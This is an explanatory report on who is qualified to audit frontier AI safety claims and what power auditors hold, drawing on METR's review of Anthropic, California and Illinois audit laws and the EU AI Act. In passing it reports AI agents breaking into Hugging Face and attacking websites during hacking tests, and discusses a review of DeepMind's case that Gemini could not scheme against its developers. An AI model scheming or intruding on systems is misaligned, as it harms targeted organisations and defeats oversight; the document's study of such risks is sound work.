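# Qualifications for external AI auditors and their authority over specialist safety judgments

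## What does an external AI auditor check?

An external AI auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI company that checks the company's safety claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, its own experts usually decide whether the model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon. The auditor reviews their finding, often with less access and less knowledge of the hazard, and nobody has settled what should happen when they disagree.

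A case from spring 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it.

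Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Five of the 16 initially chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

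METR wrote that, based on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It was persuaded by its own measurements of the model and by months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Without that additional evidence, METR would have asked for much more information, but it had no power to make Anthropic change its finding. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review under the terms of the pilot, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

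### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

People use the word "audit" loosely for several kinds of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

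METR is evaluating when it estimates the length of tasks a Claude model can complete, and doing something much closer to an audit when it compares Anthropic's argument with the survey questions and internal documents. The two can overlap. For example, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders test a developer's safety claims with methods they choose themselves.

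A certification body compares a product or an organisation with a fixed standard and issues a certificate, which others can rely on without reading the reasoning behind it. A government inspector may look at the same documents as an auditor, but can legally demand them and can usually impose penalties. An auditor's access depends on a contract or a statute.

California's new laws define an audit more narrowly. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). An auditor could do this well without judging whether a model is dangerous. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms, which seems fair for this kind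 of compliance work. The comparison fits METR's review less well, because METR had to decide whether to believe a claim about what a model can do.

A generalist auditor has training in assurance, meaning the handling of evidence, internal controls and independence, but does not do research on the hazard under review. Specialist safety staff are the company's own experts in a hazard or a safety method, such as biosecurity, cyber attack or alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). An auditor can be a specialist on one subject and a generalist on another. METR has run its own experiments on how AI affects software developers' work, so it counts as a specialist on the automation of AI research. It says it lacks the expertise on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

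### Four judgments inside one finding

A determination is a formal safety finding that a decision depends on, such as a finding that a model stays below a danger threshold. It involves at least four judgments that call for different skills, though it reads like a single technical statement.

An external auditor checks whether the company followed its stated procedure and reported the result correctly, by tracing each published statement back to the records behind it. The missing survey answer is one example of what this check can find. An auditor doesn't need to understand language models to see that "none of the participants" is a poor summary of fifteen answers and one non-answer, but does need to see the record. METR learned of the gap from its correspondence with Anthropic.

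Checking whether the measurements are sound mostly requires knowledge of statistics and experimental design. METR objected that the survey had only 16 replies and that its answer options were too coarse. The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also sent follow-up messages selectively, to people whose answers implied more risk. A survey researcher from any field could have made these points, but might have missed another that drew on knowledge from inside the AI field. METR's own randomised trials with software developers had left it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

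Outside auditors find it harder to judge what the measurements imply about the hazard. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy, reasoning that a model unable to automate AI research would not yet be automating other dangerous research either. METR thought this was likely correct but asked for an explicit argument. It did not investigate deeply because it lacked expertise in the other fields.

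Outsiders can still find flaws in an inference. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applied a general assurance method to Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. One of DeepMind's premises was that an AI under ordinary oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do such harm. The reviewers responded with two software accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost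 the firm over $460 million.

Those examples weaken the premise, and the reviewers didn't need research experience with language models to find them. But the examples don't show how likely Gemini is to cause harm. To produce a better estimate than DeepMind's, the reviewers would have needed to know much more, including which teams at Google used the model, with what tools and under what oversight, and a good deal about the model itself.

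The remaining question is whether the risk that is left is acceptable. Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about this, because no experiment could show which threshold for severe harm is right. DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues needed a definition to review the argument, so they used losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. California law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

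Deciding whether a risk is acceptable still takes technical knowledge, since nobody can weigh a risk without some idea of its size. The Frontier Model Forum notes that acceptability also depends on how the developer deploys the model and on the broader risk landscape. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks lists risk analysis and the decision to accept a risk as separate steps. Separating them makes sense because most of the people who would suffer from a mistake don't profit from the release. Whoever accepts the risk has to weigh one group's interests against the other's, which requires a mandate that neither a doctorate in biology nor an auditor's licence provides.

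### What an auditor can do about a disagreement

Two auditors with the same objection may have very different power over what happens next. The possibilities, from weakest to strongest, are roughly these:

1. The auditor comments in private, and the company decides whether anyone else hears of it. OpenAI, for example, has the final say on what its system cards (the safety documents it publishes with its models) contain about outside testers' findings, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).
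2. The auditor publishes its dissent, which the company is free to ignore. METR's review of Anthropic sits here, though only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.
3. The company must comply or explain. It may reject the auditor's finding, but only by giving its reasons in writing.
4. The auditor refuses a favourable opinion or a certificate. The company's determination stands, without the auditor's backing.
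5. The auditor overrides the company: its determination replaces the company's own, and the company must act on it.

An auditor's refusal to issue a certificate is little more than published dissent if no customer, insurer or regulator asks to see one. But if the law requires the certificate before a product can be sold, a refusal can keep the product off the market, which in practice comes close to an override.

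The power to override can also belong to someone other than the auditor. In November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed that licensed auditors send their unredacted findings to the state. Officials could then order a model's immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and would be accountable for that decision. The developer could challenge the order in court. The recommendations have no legal force until legislators approve them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

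### An invented example: the twofold threshold

In a hypothetical case, a company sets its models' danger threshold at a twofold uplift in performance on a certain biological task. It runs an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task by comparing a group that uses the model with one that doesn't. The group with the model does 1.3 times as well, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.3. The company's biologists conclude that the model is below the threshold. The external auditor, a generalist, objects that the interval includes the twofold threshold.

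The auditor is right about the statistics, and checking them requires no knowledge of biology. The interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, and this one runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. By the usual standard, the study has not ruled out a twofold uplift, but it also gives little reason to believe in one. If the true figure were 2, a study of this precision would produce an estimate of 1.3 or lower only about 5 to 8% of the time, assuming the errors are about symmetric on a logarithmic scale, as is common for ratios.

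A less strict 80% interval from the same data would end at about 1.9, below the threshold, which would reverse the answer. The result therefore depends largely on whether the company promised beforehand to keep the best estimate below 2 or the upper end of an interval, and on which interval it chose. The auditor can look this up and check that the company wrote the rule down before it saw the results. If there was no rule, the auditor can report that without deferring to anyone. The auditor can also propose a larger study. If the estimate stayed at 1.3, between 50% and 75% more participants would bring the upper end of the 95% interval down to about 2.

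The biologists know whether the task resembles the hard part of causing real harm or a part that any trained person can do without help. The volunteers may not resemble the people the company worries about. The biologists may also have evidence that the model fails at a later, harder step, in which case even a 2.3-fold improvement at this one would matter little. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on similar grounds, because of evidence from outside the study. A generalist can insist that the biologists put such reasoning in writing, and can check that the evidence exists and that they didn't first think of the reasoning after an awkward result, but only a biologist can judge whether the reasoning is correct.

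Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors subcontract specialists when a hazard calls for expertise they lack, while keeping responsibility for the whole audit. This helps a great deal, but if a hired biologist disagrees with the company's biologists, the lead auditor, a generalist, must still decide which expert to believe.

The auditor can properly write, without a biologist's help, that the study does not establish an uplift below 2, but the data do not support writing that the model is above the threshold. The biologists may be right about the model even though their study does not prove it. The remaining dispute is about how sure the company should be before it acts. The choice between the 80% and the 95% interval depends on how bad a mistaken release would be compared with a needless delay, and neither the biologists nor the auditor can settle that from their own expertise.

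### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to evaluations by independent third parties, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation ran on credits OpenAI had paid for.

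On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could not expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

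Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, but the November proposals would. CalMatters reports that they would also let the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or technical expertise. Officials would have to specify what expertise an auditor needs before they could revoke a licence for lack of it.

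## What qualifications do American laws ask for?

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq, but its laws contain very little about what an auditor has to know. AB 1405 requires auditors to list their credentials on a public register. SB 813 gives a state agency until May 2027 to decide what counts as expertise. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year and describes the work partly in terms borrowed from accounting. Officials in Sacramento and members of Congress have proposed licensing auditors, but neither proposal is law.

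Doubts about who was qualified had already held up audit requirements in California. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that an earlier draft of the law would also have made them hire an independent auditor every year. Several other attempts by legislators to require AI audits also failed. Four trade associations that opposed AB 1405 argued that auditors should be "standards-based and standards-bound professionals" with certificates proving their expertise, and that hardly any such auditors existed. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a robust way to decide who may audit, what standards they should use, and how to hold them to account, and that industry didn't object to auditing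 itself.

### Registration under AB 1405

AB 1405 covers anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit, meaning one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor registers with California's Government Operations Agency, which runs both new schemes. According to the statute's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must provide:

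- its name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which names the auditing standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

The agency charges a fee, issues a registration number and publishes the information beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The statute does not require the agency to examine applicants or check that their methods work. An auditor with no certifications to list can still register, and it has to justify claims about the accuracy of its methods only if it makes any. The statute lists no grounds for rejecting an applicant, although the agency may adopt regulations, including further professional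 standards on competence.

So registration discloses auditors' credentials without testing them. Disclosure has some value, because customers can compare auditors and journalists can check a claimed accreditation with the accrediting body. But customers have to know which credentials matter, which is hard in a field this young.

The statute has a competence rule, which auditors apply to themselves. A registered auditor must ensure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do it competently, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. A team can therefore combine an accountant with a biologist without either needing the other's training. In the invented uplift study, the auditor needed a biologist to judge the hazard but not to check the procedure. The auditor decides which kind of audit it is doing, and therefore which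 experts it needs.

Enforcement begins with a complaint of misconduct, which anyone may file through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. An auditor may not stop its own employees from reporting violations or punish them for it. This protection probably matters more than it seems to, because few other people would be able to notice that a team lacked expertise. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, which has little reason to complain about a lenient audit from an unqualified team, and the statute doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

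AB 1405 has a separate route for accountants. It treats a licensed accountant or accounting firm that registers and obeys its profession's rules as meeting the requirements on team competence, independence and the contents of reports. Those rules include the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which also requires professional competence, so accountants are not free to audit things they don't understand. The agency passes suspected violations by accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board could therefore have to decide whether a firm knew enough about, for example, a company's controls on its model's answers about pathogens, and accounting expertise would not help it much.

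It is less clear whether AB 1405 covers the work of specialist evaluation groups. An auditor who checks that a company carried out the risk assessment promised in its SB 53 framework seems to be assessing a process the company needs for compliance, which would make this a covered audit. An organisation that measures what the model can do and reports a number does not seem to be assessing such a process. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report had elements of both kinds of work. On this reading, auditors would have to register to check procedures, but some of the most technically demanding work could be done without registration.

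AB 1405 gave the agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Newsom brought this forward on 18 September 2026. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the register must open by 1 December 2027, and the agency must begin issuing numbers then. The order does not mention the ban on unregistered audits, which still starts on 1 January 2029. For about thirteen months, then, auditors will be able to register without having to. (Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 for the register in one place and 1 December in another. The order sets the May date for the IVO criteria.)

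### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 comes closer to a test of competence, because a public agency reviews applicants' evidence and decides whether to designate them. The bill defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in identifying the metrics and methods behind the assessment. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify this information.

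The agency has to write the criteria first. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it must consider, at a minimum, whether an IVO meets four:

1. It assesses the risks of an AI system or model and identifies the metrics and methods on which the assessment rests.
2. It employs or otherwise engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise".
3. It identifies and manages conflicts of interest. It may accept payment from the company under review at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.
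4. It remains independent of that company, with no operational or management dependence on it, and free from its control in reaching conclusions.

The statute doesn't define "sufficient" or name any discipline, degree, length of experience or hazard. Some vagueness is sensible, since a list of required skills written in 2026 might be outdated by 2028, and SB 813 directs the agency to review its criteria regularly. But the agency will have to specify which hazards an IVO's staff must understand and in how much depth they must be able to judge them.

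The hazards are a problem because the statute refers to the risks of AI in general and does not provide for designating an organisation for only one subject. METR, for example, specialises in the automation of AI research but not in biosecurity. If the agency designated such a group as an expert on AI risk in general, customers could easily assume that the designation covered biosecurity. If the agency required expertise in every hazard, it might have nobody to designate. It could avoid both problems by limiting each designation to named hazards, which the statute seems to allow, since it leaves the criteria to the agency. Accreditation, the formal recognition that an organisation is competent for a defined kind of work, usually has such limits.

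An early version of the bill required applicants for the equivalent role to submit a plan for dealing with specific dangers, including cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape the developer's control. The enacted law does not mention any of these dangers.

Legislators also narrowed what an IVO must be able to judge. Under the June 2026 version, the state would have considered whether an IVO could verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain a level of risk that is appropriate", given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affects. Under the enacted version, an IVO needs expertise in assessing risks but does not have to judge whether they are appropriate. An auditor can more plausibly be qualified for this narrower task.

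Several details of the wording could turn out to matter:

- The agency must "consider" the four criteria. SB 813 doesn't expressly oblige it to reject an applicant that fails one of them, although the agency could make all four compulsory when it writes its rules.
- The criteria concern a model "in operation". Companies make many of their most important determinations before release. A model that staff already use inside the company is arguably in operation, but an auditor would want the agency to confirm this.
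- An IVO may "engage" experts without employing them, which permits the subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues recommend.
- SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts compliance audits, but it also provides that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law in order to register. The second provision looks like an attempt to let in groups that study only the models.

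The agency must convene working groups to help with the criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know as well as anyone what an auditor would need to understand, but they also work for the firms that IVOs will review, and those firms may prefer auditors who are easy to satisfy. Including competing companies may help a little, although they could well share an interest in lenient audits.

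This arrangement replaced a proposed seven-member state commission. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could understand auditing and risk assessment in every field where AI is used, from health care to critical infrastructure. The objection is a strong one, and it also applies to the agency, because an agency without biosecurity expertise has to rely on others to judge whether an applicant has it.

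The agency could easily rely on existing credentials. SB 813 requires it to align its criteria with established audit and assurance standards where practicable, and to accept earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. Mondaq suggests that these might include audits under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and SOC 2, which accountants use to report on a firm's data controls. Work under these standards is good evidence that someone can audit an organisation, but weak evidence that they can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If the agency relied on them heavily, it could credit an IVO with "expertise in assessing the risks" when the IVO's expertise was in assessing management.

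The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and those procedures must take account of:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question
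- lapses in cybersecurity.

An IVO would not lose its designation for a wrong conclusion, such as passing a model that later caused harm, unless the mistake revealed incompetence or a breach of standards. This is reasonable, because catastrophes are rare and a careless auditor could approve dangerous models for years before one did any damage. But it means the agency has to judge an IVO by the quality of its work, and the annual report that each IVO owes the agency and the Legislature will help only partly. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in its governance and funding, but it need not include audit results or how accurate they proved to be.

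SB 813 set a deadline of 1 January 2028 for the criteria and procedures, and the executive order moved it to 1 May 2027. It will not be clear what an IVO must be able to do until the criteria are set.

A designation carries limited legal weight, and audits remain voluntary. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Early versions gave developers much more protection. A certificate would have been a defence against liability and, in a later draft, would have created a presumption of reasonable care that the injured person would have had to rebut. A badly qualified certifier could therefore have caused victims to lose their cases. Under the enacted wording, a court can ask how good the audit was, but the weaker protection also gives companies less reason to pay for one. Mondaq calls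 the clause's exact meaning unclear.

### California's proposal to license auditors

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs in the offices of every large frontier developer and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former executive at Google and Twitter; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

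The agency recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would need the state licence that CalMatters describes, and could lose it if they lacked independence or technical expertise.

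A licence of this kind would matter much more than a designation under SB 813, because developers would have to buy the service and only licensed organisations could sell it. The work would also be harder. UA.News reports that IVOs would have to turn the state's standards into testing procedures and then assess models continuously. An auditor who checks controls can start from a procedure someone else wrote, but designing a test for a dangerous capability requires understanding that capability.

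Loss of expertise is a useful ground for revocation, since an organisation can lose its knowledge when staff leave. If an evaluation group's only two biosecurity experts take jobs at an AI company, the group is no longer qualified to review biosecurity findings. A regulator would need to hear about such departures promptly. AB 1405 gives registered auditors 90 days to report changes that materially affect their published information, but that information doesn't have to include a list of staff.

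The agency also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that companies no longer choose their own. The purpose is independence, but officials would then have to judge which auditors are competent for each evaluation. An official assigning a cyber evaluation would need to know which licensed organisations understand cyber attacks, and couldn't learn that from a general licence for AI risk.

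None of this is law. CalMatters reports that California legislators cannot propose new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the proposed power to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

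### Illinois and the two kinds of expertise

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. The legislature passed it in spring 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, counts Illinois among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. Like California's SB 53, SB 315 requires developers to write and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It also requires an independent compliance audit every year, which California does not.

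The bill requires auditors to "conduct audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a specific set of rules for auditing financial statements, covering matters such as how to plan an audit, gather enough evidence and document the reasoning. Accounting firms use these rules every day, but a group like METR has no particular reason to know them.

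The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out their duties. A good accounting firm could do much of this, but it couldn't check some of the promises in the framework without understanding the models.

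Suppose the company in the invented example had promised in its framework to establish, before release, that its model gave less than a twofold uplift on the biological task. It ran the study, got the same inconclusive result and released the model. An auditor would have to decide whether the company had substantially complied. An accounting firm could confirm that the study took place and that the company reported the figures correctly, and it might well notice that the study had not ruled out a twofold uplift. The company would reply that its biologists had other evidence that the model was safe, and the firm would then have to decide whether that evidence was enough to fulfill the promise. An evaluation group with the right specialists could assess the biologists' argument better, but it might be much worse at assessing internal controls or assembling a file that would satisfy an accountant.

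An Illinois auditor therefore needs both kinds of knowledge, and few organisations are likely to have both already. A large accounting firm could hire people who have tested models, an evaluation group could hire assurance professionals, or the two could bid together. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which must list the people who took part and describe the method and the information reviewed. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can read the report, so they can at least see who did the work. The developer must publish a high-level summary.

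The term "best practices" may also cause trouble. Accountants have had many decades to agree on theirs, but the trade associations in California complained that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards even for basic procedures. If the associations are right, an auditor in Illinois will have some freedom to decide what the best practice is.

Virginia's HB 797 ordered a study.

### The federal draft

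In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in mid-2026. The draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs. The Center would set their qualifications, standards of practice and conflict-of-interest rules, and could suspend or revoke their licences, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records.

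On paper, the draft would require more of auditors than Illinois does. Besides verifying compliance, an IVO would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation were adequate. A company can fully comply with a bad framework, and an auditor needs some knowledge of the hazard to see that the framework is bad, for example that it tests for an easy step in making a weapon and ignores a hard one. The draft lets the Center decide what qualifies someone to make that judgment, much as SB 813 leaves the decision to California's agency. The Center also evaluates AI systems itself, though, which should make it easier to recognise competence in others.

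A discussion draft is a text that its sponsors circulate for comment, and it binds nobody.

### What the laws provide when an auditor disagrees

Neither California law contains a procedure for an auditor who concludes that a company's specialists are wrong. Under AB 1405 the auditor must exercise "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment", so it can't adopt the specialists' view merely because they are specialists. But the statute gives no guidance on how much weight to give their knowledge.

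The auditor can record its objection in its report, which must set out the results with supporting documentation, suggest a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate, and describe any material gaps in the evidence or in the access the auditor received. The company would receive the report but could ignore it. This puts the auditor close to the bottom of the scale of powers, where it can only comment privately. SB 813 protects an IVO's freedom to reach its own conclusions but doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Newsom's order describes IVOs as making "recommendations".

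In Illinois, officials may read the report, so they could learn of a disagreement between the auditor and the company. But the report's required contents concern compliance and internal controls. An auditor who thinks a model is more dangerous than the company believes would have to describe this as a failure to follow the framework or the law, and sometimes no such failure will have occurred.

Anthropic proposed a more direct approach in a June 2026 policy framework, which the committee describes. Evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report, addressing its analytical rigour and stating whether they disagree with any key claim, above all the overall level of risk in each category. Developers could protect confidential information but otherwise generally could not restrict what evaluators published. This would make the kind of review METR carried out on Anthropic a legal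 requirement, without the company's veto, but would still leave the decision with the company.

| Instrument | Status and dates | Whom it covers | Competence it requires | Who judges competence | Where an auditor's objection goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law. Register due by 1 December 2027; unregistered audits banned from 1 January 2029 | Anyone conducting covered AI audits | A team that collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills | The auditor, then the agency if someone complains; the Board of Accountancy for accountants | To the audited company |
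| California SB 813 | Law. Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Auditors that seek designation as IVOs | Expertise in assessing AI risks; "sufficient" technical staff | Government Operations Agency | No set procedure |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Not law | IVOs reviewing large frontier developers | Sufficient technical expertise, which the IVO must maintain | The state, through licences | To state regulators, unredacted |
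| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Auditors of large frontier developers | Audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | The developer chooses the auditor; officials may read the report | To the developer and state officials, with a public summary |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | IVOs auditing large frontier developers | Qualifications that the federal Center would set | The Center, through licences | To the Center, which may refer matters to the Attorney General |

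## What qualifications do European rules ask for?

The EU's AI Act uses outside experts in two ways. For some high-risk products, such as face recognition systems, it relies on notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has authorised to assess whether products meet legal requirements. For general-purpose models, including frontier models, it relies on evaluators hired by the developers and scientists selected by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Notified bodies therefore do not have to decide whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

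### What a notified body has to know

*Article 31*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a notified body to have "the requisite competence in the specific field". The body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

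Like California's SB 813, Article 31 leaves "sufficient" undefined and names no degree or length of experience. It is stricter about contracting work out. A notified body needs enough competence of its own to evaluate the work outside parties do for it, so a body that knew nothing about speech recognition couldn't comply by hiring a consultant and forwarding the consultant's report. Subcontractors must also meet Article 31's requirements, and the notified body takes full responsibility for their work, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*.

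The European rule addresses the problem in the invented uplift study, where the lead auditor had to decide which biologist to believe. California's AB 1405 asks only that an audit team collectively have the necessary skills, so the person in charge may be unable to follow the specialist's reasoning. The European rule requires the organisation to have someone who can. It doesn't specify how expert that person must be, and it is hard to see how it could. Judging a specialist's work usually takes less knowledge than doing it, but how much less depends on the subject.

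Before subcontracting any work, a notified body also needs the agreement of the provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The rule is understandable because companies have trade secrets to protect, but it also lets them reject outside experts they expect to be difficult.

Each notified body may assess only certain kinds of system. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, added a list of codes that a body must choose from when it applies for designation. Eleven codes refer to types of regulated product, three to biometric systems and eight to the technology involved, such as text or image processing.

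These codes would not help much with frontier models, because they sort systems by product and technology, not by hazard. One code covers all generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. AI agents fall under a code for "other emerging AI technologies". An organisation that understands generative models thoroughly would have the same code whether or not it could follow a biologist's argument about pathogens. This matters less for ordinary products, since a body that has worked on medical devices for years already knows how they injure patients.

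A notified body can lose its competence after it is designated. It has to update its documents whenever relevant changes occur, so that the national authority can check that it still meets Article 31. Article 37 of the Act also requires the Commission to investigate, where necessary, when there are reasons to doubt a body's competence.

### Which systems go to a notified body

Companies may assess many high-risk systems themselves. The rules below come from the European Commission's *Article 43* and, for products, from the Omnibus. The Omnibus also postponed the requirements, which would have applied from August 2026 to the uses in the first two rows and from August 2027 to products.

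| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards and prefers to assess the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
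| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

Whether a biometric system needs a third-party assessment depends largely on harmonised standards, the European technical standards that a company can follow to show that it complies with the Act. These standards are late, which is one of the reasons the Omnibus gives for the postponement. If they are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued specifications to replace them, every provider of a biometric system will need a third-party assessment. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority carries out the assessment instead of a notified body.

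The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for the uses in the second row too. Before it does, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Opponents of AB 1405 in California also raised doubts about capacity.

To avoid a shortage of assessors for products, the Omnibus lets existing notified bodies start early. For example, a body that already certifies medical devices may assess the AI inside them if the authorities checked its independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31 when they approved it. It must then apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus taking effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus took effect three days after publication on 24 July 2026, so the deadline falls in late January 2028. Until then,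 the quality of these assessments will depend heavily on how carefully the authorities checked a device certifier's knowledge of machine learning.

Where the law requires a notified body, its refusal is close to an override, although the provider can appeal under Article 44.

A frontier developer could still be assessed by a notified body if it built, for example, an emotion recognition product on its own general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office would then be responsible for any third-party assessment that the Act required. The Commission would have to delegate the work to a notified body and could withdraw the delegation immediately if the body did it badly. Providers of biometric systems can normally choose any notified body, so delegation by the Commission removes one reason for the body to be lenient. The notified body would still assess the product, not whether the underlying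 model was dangerous in other ways.

### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

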